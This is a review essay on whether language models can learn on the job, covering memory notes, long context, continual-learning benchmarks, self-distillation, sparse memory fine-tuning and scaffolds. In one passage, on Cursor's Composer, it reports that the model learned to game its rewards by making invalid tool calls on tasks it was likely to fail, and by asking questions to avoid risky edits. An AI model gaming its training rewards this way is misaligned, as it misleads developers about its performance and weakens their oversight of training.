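FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, fits LLM-Modulo well enough that Kambhampati and colleagues cite it as related work, and the proofs in Lean follow the same pattern of proposals and outside checks. The checker does not take over the planning, because Lean's kernel only accepts or rejects what a model has written and cannot choose what to try next. Picking one answer out of a million supplies at most 20 bits of information, probably less than a single line of a proof contains. A system can make such choices many times, and Lean's error messages supply more information, but most of the structure still has to come from whatever proposes the steps. The disguised block-stacking problems also show this, since a perfect checker was little use to a model with no plausible plans.

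People did more of the planning in some cases than in others. OpenAI's staff redirected thousands of agents, and Alpöge chose the setting in which to look for a proof. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, which leaves a person little opportunity to steer a proof. For these problems at least, the model, scaffold and checker together seem to supply planning, in the sense that they pass the test, and the same checker works for all of mathematics.

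Someone still has to pose the problem. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research has many similarly well-defined problems. His reply shows how far a system can get with a precise goal, but a business may not know exactly what it wants until it sees a bad result.

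Models can help write new checkers. Kambhampati and colleagues tried this on travel plans with a budget and other constraints. The models wrote working checks for many of the rules and, with light supervision, listed the kinds of checks the task needed. The resulting loop raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate about sixfold, but the best earlier methods had managed only 0.7%. In the shop, the program that compares debits with credits would still accept an entry that counts the crate deposits as part of the cost of the drinks, because that entry balances. To catch the mistake, the program would need a rule based on what the shopkeeper said on the third day.

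## Can long context, retrieval and notes stand in for learning on the job?

If a shopkeeper explained the rule for crate deposits to a new bookkeeper on the third day, the bookkeeper would still know it on the fourth. A language model can use the rule only when the explanation is in its context window, so it has to reread the explanation every day.

### Ways to carry text between sessions

The simplest method is to keep everything in the context window. The shopkeeper never closes the conversation, so his remark and all later invoices stay there.

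Retrieval keeps the text in a database outside the model and fetches only what seems relevant. A typical system turns each stored passage and the current request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's. An invoice from the drinks supplier would probably bring up the remark about crates, but an invoice for gas cylinders might not, even though the cylinders also carry a deposit.

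A model can also write notes for itself. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes the usual routine. When a task ends, the scaffold has the model pick out lessons that may matter later and adds them to a file called MEMORY.md, which it loads into the context window when the next task starts. The agent keeps separate progress notes during each task, and the scaffold clears these before the next one. Compaction also replaces experience with a written summary, but does so in the middle of a session.

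Current assistants combine these methods. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), Claude Cowork and Codex have built-in routines for saving memories and "skills", written procedures that an agent can load when needed. The developers set the routines, but the agent has some choice about what to save. Saving memories and skills does not change the model's weights.

### What a long context costs

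A transformer uses earlier text through a mechanism called attention. In every layer, each token gets two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To process a new token, the network compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens and blends their values, giving more weight to the closer matches. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the program stores them in a KV cache instead of recalculating them.

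In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel works out the size of this cache for Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024 with 70 billion weights. Each token adds 320 kilobytes, so a million tokens take up 320 gigabytes. The weights, at 16 bits each, take up 140 gigabytes. The model learned from 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for only about 0.075 bits per training token (70 billion × 16 / 15 trillion). By this measure, reading a token in context stores 35 million times as much as training on it. Patel uses the comparison to explain why models learn so much faster in context than in training.

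The ratio overstates the difference in learning, though. The program can rebuild the whole cache from the text and the weights, so the cache holds no more information about a job than the text does. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Most of the 2.6 million bits that the cache stores per token are there to save the program from repeating computation.

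The arithmetic is a better guide to cost, because all users can share one copy of the weights but each needs a separate cache. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) puts the cache at 84 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens on a 70-billion-weight Llama model, about twice Patel's figure. It also reports that raising each user's context to 128,000 tokens cuts a chip's total output by a factor of 77 when many users share it.

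At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, a person thinks through 48,000 tokens in an eight-hour day and 6 million in six months of workdays. To hold those 6 million tokens for a single employee, Llama 3 would need 1.9 terabytes of cache, nearly fourteen times the size of its weights. Newer designs can handle much longer contexts, and Patel doesn't think architecture is the fundamental obstacle.

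### Six months in the window

Patel lays out the optimistic case before arguing against it. People often say that a new employee isn't worth the cost for the first six months. If those six months fit into the context window, the model might never need to change its weights. Patel estimates that models need about a million times more data than people during training, but that training happens once and serves billions of sessions. The user depends on how well the model learns within a session, and this has been improving. Gemini, for example, learned to translate Kalamang using a dictionary and a grammar.

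*Magnolia* (2026) shows how much saved facts can help. It reports on a chemistry agent that keeps rules and notes from earlier work, and compares results on four of the project's tasks with and without this memory. One task involved setting up docking, a simulation of how molecules fit together. Without memory, DeepSeek v4.1-flash passed 1 of 10 checks in one run and 4 in another. With memory, it and Kimi K2.7 passed all 10 in every run. When the models were given the decisive facts directly, they passed the checks that had separated the runs with memory from those without, so they had lacked knowledge, not reasoning ability. But the answer keys came from the agent's own memory, so the test shows that models can use good notes and provides little evidence of whether they will write them.

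One objection is that models often get worse as the context gets longer. Dario Amodei told Patel that this may happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then run it on long ones. Patel cautiously takes this as a sign that practice on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones. If so, a context window that can hold six months of work won't help much unless developers can also train models to use it.

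Models can keep improving over a working day. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, tracked five models on 134 tasks for 12 hours. The curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.8's scores rises from about 0.30 after one hour to 0.51 after twelve, and levels off at 0.55. The curve doesn't separate learning from extra effort, so part of this rise may come from having more time to try things.

### Notes for the next saxophonist

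Patel's main objection is that having a transcript of past work is not the same as having learned a skill from it. He argues that people get better at a job by compressing what happened into intuitions and general knowledge, and that forgetting the details helps them generalize. A cache that grows with every session doesn't compress experience in this way or discard the details.

He doesn't think notes solve the problem either. "I just don't think you can accumulate new skills by passing yourself notes," he writes. He returns to his example of saxophone students who pass written notes from one to the next. Each student is still a beginner, however good the notes become.

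The comparison fits some jobs better than others. A model's weights already contain a great deal about bookkeeping and programming, so a model starting a new session in either job is more like a professional saxophonist reading another player's markings on an unfamiliar score. The markings may be all the saxophonist needs to perform the piece well, but they wouldn't teach a technique the saxophonist had never learned. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly says that memories and documentation can give a model the right information, but predicts that real gains in intelligence will come only with the next generation of models.

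### A test with hidden structure

To test whether systems improve with experience, researchers have to separate what a system learned on the job from what its model could already do. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does this with six tasks, each a series of 12 to 120 related problems. The systems fix bugs in two software projects, map radio transmitters, predict patients' survival from a series of medical studies, answer questions about a database, play poker and forecast furniture sales. The problems in each task share a structure that a model couldn't have learned in training but can work out from the problems themselves. Two or three specialists reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that experience should help.

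The database task has 40 questions about products and reviews. Nobody tells the system how the database is organized. For example, verified purchases are in a column named "vrf", and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores 1 minus the share of queries used. That is 0.80 for three queries and 0.93 for one, so the system scores higher if it remembers where things are. After question 20, the researchers change the database, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

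Each system works through the problems in two ways. In the stateful run, it keeps whatever its memory method saves. In the stateless run, it starts afresh on every problem. The difference shows what experience added, and dividing by the room for improvement makes tasks comparable:

normalized gain = (stateful score − stateless score) / (maximum score − stateless score)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

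The table shows the average gains for the two models Asawa and colleagues tested with several memory methods. With the notepad method, the model carries over only its notes, which it keeps rewriting. Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a "playbook" of lessons after each problem. Claude Code and Codex keep one long conversation and compact it. The revised figures come from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page as of late November 2026.

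| Model | Memory method | Gain in the paper | Revised gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full context | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full context | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
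| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

Keeping the full context produced the largest gain in the paper, but only about a quarter of the possible improvement. None of the memory systems had a clear advantage over keeping everything, and ACE and the notepad usually did worse. Asawa and colleagues concluded that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems, which is a little too strong. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as full context, and the margins of error on those two figures are 6 and 9 points.

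### When memory makes things worse

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In furniture sales, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the best result of any system, with its total score rising from 4.3 out of 12 without experience to 10.1. In poker, the same model won 317 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) over 120 hands when it played each hand afresh, but only 115 when it kept notes. The opponents followed fixed rules that a good player could have exploited, but the opponents changed several times during the series, and advice about one could be harmful against the next.

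Asawa and colleagues found that systems often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. They also saw the opposite error, where one recent result outweighed everything before it. In one sales run, the agent decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. When the next score was slightly lower, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of about 16% a year, from 321 to 580. Even systems with the whole history in context relied too much on recent problems.

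A system may also fail to use what it has saved. In the medical task, each study measured only some of the factors that affect survival, so the agent had to combine evidence from several. When one agent reached the fifteenth study, it had already seen definitions of the factors that study left out. It still decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups belonged to "a different study schema", gave them all the same survival estimates, and scored almost nothing.

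The benchmark has two important gaps. Asawa and colleagues tested only methods that work through context and notes, not methods that update the weights. They also had no human scores for comparison, though Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, is working on some. A gain of 25% would be close to human performance if experienced analysts managed 30%, but far below it if they managed 90%.

### Newer models and longer histories

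The leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems in late November, but *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) reports results for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. With four memory methods, including Mem0 and ACE, its average gains were only 4% to 12.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from fixing software, where gains ranged from 23% to 50%, and from forecasting sales. In the medical task, all four methods made the model slightly worse. The four methods were baselines for a new method that the paper proposes, so its researchers had little reason to tune them carefully. Still, the results provide no evidence that a stronger model alone fixes the problem.

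Full context may also look better in a short test than it would in a real job. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) argues this from a longer series of 174 questions about a Formula 1 database. As the context fills with what the model has learned about the database, the model has more to read for each new question. If every question adds the same amount of text and the model rereads all of it each time, the total reading grows roughly with the square of the number of questions. Going from 40 questions to 174 multiplies the questions by 4.4 and the reading by nearly 19. Providers reduce the repeated processing by storing the cache between requests, but the cache still takes up storage.

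### What kind of experience carries over

Several later tests also leave the weights fixed. Their tasks are very different, but the results are broadly similar: experience helps most when it gives the model something concrete to reuse, such as a fact, a worked method or a piece of code.

The clearest evidence comes from *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In one part of the benchmark, a model tries a computing problem and then sees the right answer, either alone or with an explanation and working code. It then has to solve the same kind of problem with new inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems after a full explanation with code, and 6% after seeing only the answer. All seven models scored 32 to 90 points higher with the full explanation than with the answer alone. The answer alone still helped the stronger models somewhat. On problems that GPT-5.4 answered under all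 three conditions, it solved 57% with no example, 74% after seeing an answer and 96% after a full explanation.

This result suggests that a note giving a rule for separating deposits from costs, with an example, might be enough to help with the shop's accounts the next day. A note that said only "The correct entry was £40" would help little. The test doesn't show whether the model could have written such a rule itself, because the researchers supplied the explanations and the code.

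Strategies carried over much less well. In another part of the benchmark, the model solves a mystery by asking up to 20 questions. Cheng and colleagues compared five models' scores on a new story with and without the records of six earlier stories, including their solutions and examples of good questioning. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 12.6 points out of 100. The other four ranged from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 5.9, too small to distinguish from chance with only seven stories. All five had scored far higher when they also saw the opening questions of a good dialogue for the story at hand, which suggests that they could continue a good line of questioning but mostly didn't learn how to start one.

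A third part has the model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year, with summaries of its recent actions. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro kept buying products that didn't fit the machine's small slots. In three of its five runs it eventually adopted a workable way to stock the machine, and in the other two it went bankrupt. GPT-5.4's earnings rose from $5.69 a day in the first three months to $7.67 in the last three, while Kimi K2.6's fell from $5.89 to $2.86 as it restocked less often.

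### A head start or a better method?

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied when during a task earlier work helps. Five agents worked through series of three to five machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. Each agent did this once with its conversation and files from earlier problems, and once starting every problem from scratch. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with the earlier material led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the end, the lead had shrunk to about one point. Only Sonnet 4.6 had clearly better final results, by 7.6 points.

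Most of the early lead came from reaching a first working solution sooner, by nine minutes in Kimi K3's case. When the researchers accounted for the time and quality of the first solution, no agent with experience improved its work faster than the same agent without it. Experience gave the agents a head start but didn't make them better at research. A head start can help a lot when time is short, and agents may need a longer series than this to develop a better method. Most of the comparisons also rest on a single pair of runs.

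Qin and colleagues then tested whether the content of notes matters. Before each energy-forecasting problem, a fresh agent received notes from earlier problems in the same series, notes from an unrelated series, or none. For three of the four models, relevant notes improved the first solution by about 3 to 6 points compared with unrelated ones, but slowed the search for better solutions. Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, final results were about as good with unrelated notes as with relevant ones. In one case, very specific notes kept Sonnet working on a weaker type of forecasting model.

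Earlier experience can help or interfere with a new task, so researchers need to know how the tasks in a series are related. *AgentCL*, a 2026 benchmark of coding, research and reasoning tasks, criticizes many tests for stringing tasks together with little analysis of how they are related. It builds its own series from tasks that share parts of their solutions. *ContinualSkillBench* arranges 100 linked problems in each of five fields so that skills from earlier problems should be useful in later ones. It reports that working through them in order generally helps, though the benefit varies widely across models and fields.

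### Practice without improvement

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to ordinary office work. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task is a series of five assignments that build on one another, and a system has to pass each assignment to reach the next. In one task, an engineer's assistant compares two versions of a chip design, diagnoses a bug, adapts the fix, gets it through a security review and writes a list of known faults for customers.

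The best of 17 systems, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42% of the assignments with one attempt at each. When it could revise failed attempts after feedback, it passed 48% and finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. With feedback, the median system passed the first assignment in 62.5% of tasks and all five in 8.3%. A system that learned nothing and had a constant 62.5% chance of passing each assignment would finish 9.5% of tasks, so there is no obvious sign of improvement. However, the later assignments may be harder, which would hide any learning. The researchers say they would need to repeat the test with memory reset before each task to measure what memory contributes.

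Epoch AI gave models a simpler chance to learn by having them play the same game repeatedly. In Earthborne Rangers, a cooperative card game, playing through the tested part once takes people two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map. Epoch encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes, and told them that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count. Over as many as 30 playthroughs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed almost no improvement and stayed far below an expert human's score of 20 out of 21.

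## Can a deployed model go on learning in its weights?

In these tests, the models could change their notes and their context but not their weights. The alternative is to keep training a model while people use it, so that a rule users give it on the third day is in its weights by the fourth. Running another training step is easy, but keeping that step from damaging other things the model has learned is much harder.

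### Why developers freeze the weights

A network has no separate place for each thing it learns, so a change that helps with a new task can make it worse at many old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. By the end, its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions had fallen by 89%.

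Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old training data with the new, but the amount of old data needed grows as the model gains experience. They can also limit how far the weights move, but this leaves less room to learn. *iSDFT* (Khamis, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a dilemma between stability and plasticity. It points out that keeping each update small doesn't resolve the dilemma, because a model that stays close to the previous day's version can still drift far from the one its developers tested.

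Long training on a series of tasks can also make a network worse at learning anything new. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) treats this loss of plasticity as an obstacle separate from forgetting.

Learning from one user is harder still, because the user may state a preference only once and repeated training on one sentence can distort the model. Lin and colleagues filled each training step with 64 paraphrases of a single fact. Someone also has to retest the model after every change, and if each customer has a different version, to test them all.

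### Learning to do without the note

The most discussed method, on-policy self-distillation, relies on the fact that a model often does a task well when the right material is in its context. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. Both are given the task, but only the teacher is given a demonstration. The student generates an answer, and training moves its probabilities toward those the teacher assigns to the same text. The method is "on-policy" because the student generates the training text.

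The quantity to minimize is:

loss = average over y of log [P(y | x) / P(y | x, c)]

Here x is the task, c is the extra material, and y is an answer the student writes without c. The numerator is the student's probability of writing y, and the denominator is the teacher's. The loss is zero only when the two probabilities are equal for every answer. Shenfeld and colleagues got better results from a version of the formula that swaps the student and teacher.

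Suppose an invoice lists £200 for drinks and £40 for crates, and c is the shopkeeper's rule about deposits. When choosing an account for the £40, the student gives "purchases" a probability of 95% and "deposits" 5%. The teacher gives them 10% and 90%. This choice adds 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90), or about 2, to the loss. The student and teacher agree on the date and the supplier's name, so those tokens add almost nothing. Training on this loss therefore mostly changes the choice of account, whereas training the model to predict a session's whole transcript would be much less selective. If training on this loss works, the model will record the next deposit correctly in a new session with no note.

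Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on chemistry questions, the use of software tools and clinical questions, in sequence. With self-distillation, it kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations, each skill declined once training moved on. They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining, and compared several methods:

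| Method | Every detail correct | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No new training | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Right article in the context window | 91% | 100% |

The weights thus held the new facts almost as well as the context window did. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. It also depends on a capable teacher. In chemistry, it scored lower than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter model and 7 points higher with a 14-billion-parameter model.

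All of this required sets of demonstrations or a large collection of questions. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work, so the shopkeeper's single remark is a harder case than any they tested.

### Learning from failed attempts

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, replaced the demonstration with feedback. When a program crashes, the teacher model receives the error message and reassesses each token of the failed attempt, whereas RLVR would supply only a failing score. The method raised a model's score on competitive programming problems from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for a strong version of RLVR. The model's average on tests of other abilities fell from 43.5 to 42.4, a slightly smaller drop than under RLVR.

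They also compared learning in weights with learning in context, using nine programming problems that the model almost never solved. In one setup, feedback from earlier attempts accumulated in the context window. In the other, the model trained on the feedback after every 16 attempts and started the next ones without it in context. Within 2,750 attempts, training found a solution in 53% of cases, compared with 42% for independent attempts and 36% for accumulated feedback. The context window filled after about 1,000 attempts, which may explain part of the difference. This is good evidence that updating weights can do things that rereading feedback does not, but few jobs allow thousands of attempts with an exact error report after each.

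The same method did worse in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which tested it in continual post-training. Models trained with it forgot more than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and sometimes collapsed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues traced part of the problem to a feedback loop. The teacher and the student are the same model, so the teacher picks up oddities in the student's writing and then reinforces them. Hübotter and colleagues had also seen training become unstable when they did nothing to slow the teacher's changes. They tested forgetting after training on a single kind of task, which is a milder test than continual post-training.

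Self-distillation can also remove useful habits. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) cites research in which self-distillation sometimes harmed mathematical reasoning. A teacher that has seen a solution expresses less doubt, and the student learns to do the same without having seen the solution.

To limit this kind of drift, Khamis and colleagues move the student only partway toward the teacher and penalize it for departing from a frozen copy of the original model. On tests of earlier abilities, 73% of scores stayed within half a point of the original model's, compared with 52% for the best alternative. The penalty presumably also limits how much a model could learn over years of work.

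### Choosing which weights to change

Sparse memory fine-tuning, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, confines each update to a small part of the network. They replaced part of one layer with a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. Before an update, the training program scores every slot:

score = share of current use × log [(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

B is the number of background samples of ordinary text, and b is how many of them use the slot. With 1,000 samples, a slot that all of them use scores zero, because log(1001/1001) is zero. The program changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores, so it leaves that slot alone even if the new fact uses it heavily.

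With this method, the model learned at least as many of the trivia facts, and its score on the other questions fell by 11% instead of 89%. With LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, the score fell by 71%. Lin and colleagues built the memory slots into the model before pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to models that are already pretrained and also reports minimal forgetting. Lin and colleagues tested facts and documents, which are easier to keep separate than skills that share many steps.

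### Training while reading

Test-time training updates a model's weights for the particular input it is working on. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built a 3-billion-parameter model that can look back directly at only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes a training step on what it has just read, changing some of the weights in a quarter of its layers. Earlier training set the starting weights so that these steps would help.

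With 128,000 tokens of text, this model predicted the next token slightly better than a model with full attention, which can look back at all the text, and it ran 2.7 times faster. But it was very poor at recalling details, finding a hidden passkey 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the full-attention model. In the shop, it might learn what the invoices usually look like but fail to recall a supplier's account number.

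Each updated layer also has a frozen part, which protects what the model learned in pretraining. The updates don't last, because every new document starts from the same weights. Training the model to learn this way was 3.4 times slower than ordinary training on short texts.

### Models that write their own lessons

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage, write down what followed from it, and train on those statements. They used reinforcement learning to reward statements that helped the retrained model answer questions without seeing the passage.

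The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training and 33.5% after training on the passage itself. Training on statements it wrote about the passage raised this to 39.7%, and learning to write better statements raised it to 47.0%. Training on statements from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%. This suggests that the form of the training text matters a lot, and that a model can learn to produce a useful form.

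Forgetting remained a problem, with accuracy on earlier passages gradually declining as the model learned new ones. Judging each set of statements also meant retraining and testing the model, which took 30 to 45 seconds, and every passage needed questions with known answers. An office would need another way to tell whether a lesson had helped.

### Practice in a simulation

A model with little real experience could also practice in a simulation of its work. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel calls this "dreaming" and describes it as speculative. His example is EfficientZero, which learned Atari games by playing dozens of imagined games for each step in the real one. He thinks it would probably beat a human novice if both had two hours with a new game.

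Tandon and colleagues cite AlphaProof as an example, which reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It used a language model to write easier versions of each problem and then practiced on them with reinforcement learning.

Games and proofs have rules that a computer can apply exactly. To simulate an office, a model would have to predict how the office's customers, colleagues and suppliers behave, which is much of what it needs to learn. If the simulation counted deposits as costs, practising in it would reinforce the mistake.

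### Learning from every user, or from one

Some products already learn from use. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, updates the model behind Tab, its completion feature, based on which suggested edits users accept. Patel says that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and that all of them train it toward the same objective. A shopkeeper who corrected 20 entries a day would need about 55,000 years to make 400 million corrections.

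*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent. The company collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights and tests the new model for regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. In a controlled comparison, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%.

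Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. The training program at first ignored attempts with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it avoided risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor's staff noticed both habits and changed the rewards, which would be hard to do separately for thousands of workplaces.

Shared updates can teach a model how programmers generally react, but not what one office wants when others want something else. Tandon and colleagues similarly point out that a chatbot its developers update every hour changes over time but is the same for everyone at any moment. Patel had not seen a product learn different things for different users. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues said they were exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. Cursor announced Composer 2.5 in May and credited its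 improvements to larger-scale training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods.

Narrower software has gone further than language models. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports on a continual-learning feature from the company MVTec that adapts machine vision to changes in a factory's production.

### Agents built to keep learning

Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn from their own experience throughout their lives. They told Sequoia Capital that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations of it need constant updating. For that reason they call synthetic data "a big mistake". The same objection applies to dreaming.

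Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) introduced. The algorithm trains a network in the usual way but keeps resetting selected units to random values, so that part of the network can always learn. Over thousands of successive image-recognition tasks, ordinary networks gradually lost their ability to learn, and continual backpropagation prevented this.

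Those experiments were about loss of plasticity. A network can stay able to learn and still forget earlier tasks, so the experiments don't establish Sutton's claim about forgetting. The same ideas may also help with forgetting, but to support his claim, Oak Lab would have to show an agent that keeps old skills while learning a long series of new ones.

### Would success count as post-training?

If post-training means any training after pretraining, all lasting updates to a deployed language model count as post-training, and the optimists could claim almost any success as support for their view. Asking what developers had to change is more informative.

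Self-distillation needs no new kind of network, because the teacher is the same model with more text in its context. If it works, the model could already learn from that text, and training made the learning last. That would support Aschenbrenner's side. If lasting learning instead requires memory slots or a new learning algorithm, the skeptics were right that a component was missing, even if engineers can add it to an existing model. Sutton's stronger view would gain support if agents that did not start as language models learned better on the job.

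The case for self-distillation also depends on how well models learn in context. On Continual Learning Bench, models that kept the full history achieved at best about a quarter of the possible improvement. If a model draws the wrong conclusion from a week of sales, distillation could train that mistake into its weights and carry it into every later session.

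## Can a model absorb the work of its scaffold?

Self-distillation can move the content of a note from the context window into the weights. Besides holding notes, a scaffold controls what the model sees, when it runs again and which of its answers are kept. If training can move that work into the weights too, a scaffold may be only a temporary aid.

### From the prompt to the weights

Step-by-step reasoning has already made this move, from a request in the prompt to something that o1 learned in training.

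Tool calling followed a similar path. A scaffold can describe a command format in its prompt, look for text in that format in each reply, and run the program that the text names. Developers now train models on many examples of such calls. *Better Models*, a blog post from July 2026, explains that a call is still only text that the scaffold has to check and carry out. The model therefore learns to choose a tool and word the call, but the tool itself stays outside the model.

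A model may also absorb the quirks of one scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields, such as "requireUnique", when they called the file-editing tool of Pi, a coding scaffold. Pi rejected these calls, even though the edits themselves were usually correct. Older Claude models did not make this mistake, but Opus 4.8 made it about 20% of the time when continuing one user's session. *Better Models* suggests that Anthropic trains its models in Claude Code or something similar. Claude Code silently drops fields it doesn't recognize, so a model trained there would not be penalized for inventing them. This explanation is a guess, since Anthropic keeps the details of its training private.

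Newer models have also made some scaffold parts unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks too early as it neared the perceived limit of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers cleared the window and passed a written handoff to a fresh agent. Opus 4.5 no longer tended to finish early, and the resets became what Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls "dead weight". Other parts, such as compaction, became more useful because later models were better at choosing what to keep in their summaries. On a test of web research, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much compaction the scaffold allowed, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup.

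### Is it better to wait for the next model?

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that the most effective methods in 70 years of AI research have been general ones that make use of computation. Building human knowledge into a system helps in the short term, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and general methods eventually overtake such systems. A scaffold with instructions to plan, write one feature, then test it contains an engineer's knowledge of how to work. By Sutton's argument, a model with more training should eventually do better without those instructions.

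Sutton's argument doesn't count against every scaffold, however. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) recounts one of his examples, chess, where brute-force search on special hardware beat programs built on expert knowledge. A scaffold like AlphaEvolve also searches, and it can use more computation to test more programs, so it is more like the general methods that won in Sutton's examples than the methods that lost.

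An engineer at Anthropic tested which parts of a scaffold were still needed when a new model arrived. The scaffold had a planner, a builder and a tester, and produced whole applications from a short request. With Opus 4.5, the builder worked on one feature at a time. When asked for a program for making video games, the scaffold produced one with a playable game, while a single agent produced one whose characters did not respond to the controls. The scaffold cost over 20 times as much. With Opus 4.6, the engineer no longer had to divide the work into features, and the builder worked coherently for more than two hours. But the applications were less ambitious without the planner, and the tester still caught serious gaps, such as a record button that recorded nothing in a music program. These are one person's judgments of a few applications.

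Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) report scores in *Harness-Zero* that allow a more direct comparison between a better model and a better scaffold. They ran two models in a minimal scaffold with a single command-line tool, and again in scaffolds that an AI had optimized for each kind of task. The table shows the percentage of tasks each combination completed. For the work across applications, success meant completing a group of three related tasks.

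| Kind of task | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, minimal | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, optimized | GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | GPT-5.6 Sol, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets | 76 | 77 | 83 | 84 |
| Working across several applications | 75 | 91 | 96 | 95 |
| Finding the starting materials of a chemical reaction | 31 | 56 | 50 | 66 |

On the first two kinds of task, switching to the stronger model helped more than optimizing the scaffold. In chemistry, the weaker model with the optimized scaffold beat the stronger model without it, and the stronger model with the optimized scaffold did best. Each score comes from one run on 100 tasks or 56 groups, so differences of a few points mean little.

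Waiting is reasonable when the scaffold supplies a general way of working that developers are likely to train into the next model. Liu and Han's finding that Opus 5 did about as well in a year-old release of Claude Code is consistent with this. But waiting is a poor strategy when the scaffold supplies local facts. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, the software engineer Osmani complains that people blame the model and wait for the next version when the agent just didn't know about a convention they could have written in a file.

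### Training the scaffold in

Developers can also try to train a scaffold's behavior into a model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes the natural test of whether this worked, which is to remove the outside resource (here, the scaffold) and see whether the model still acts appropriately.

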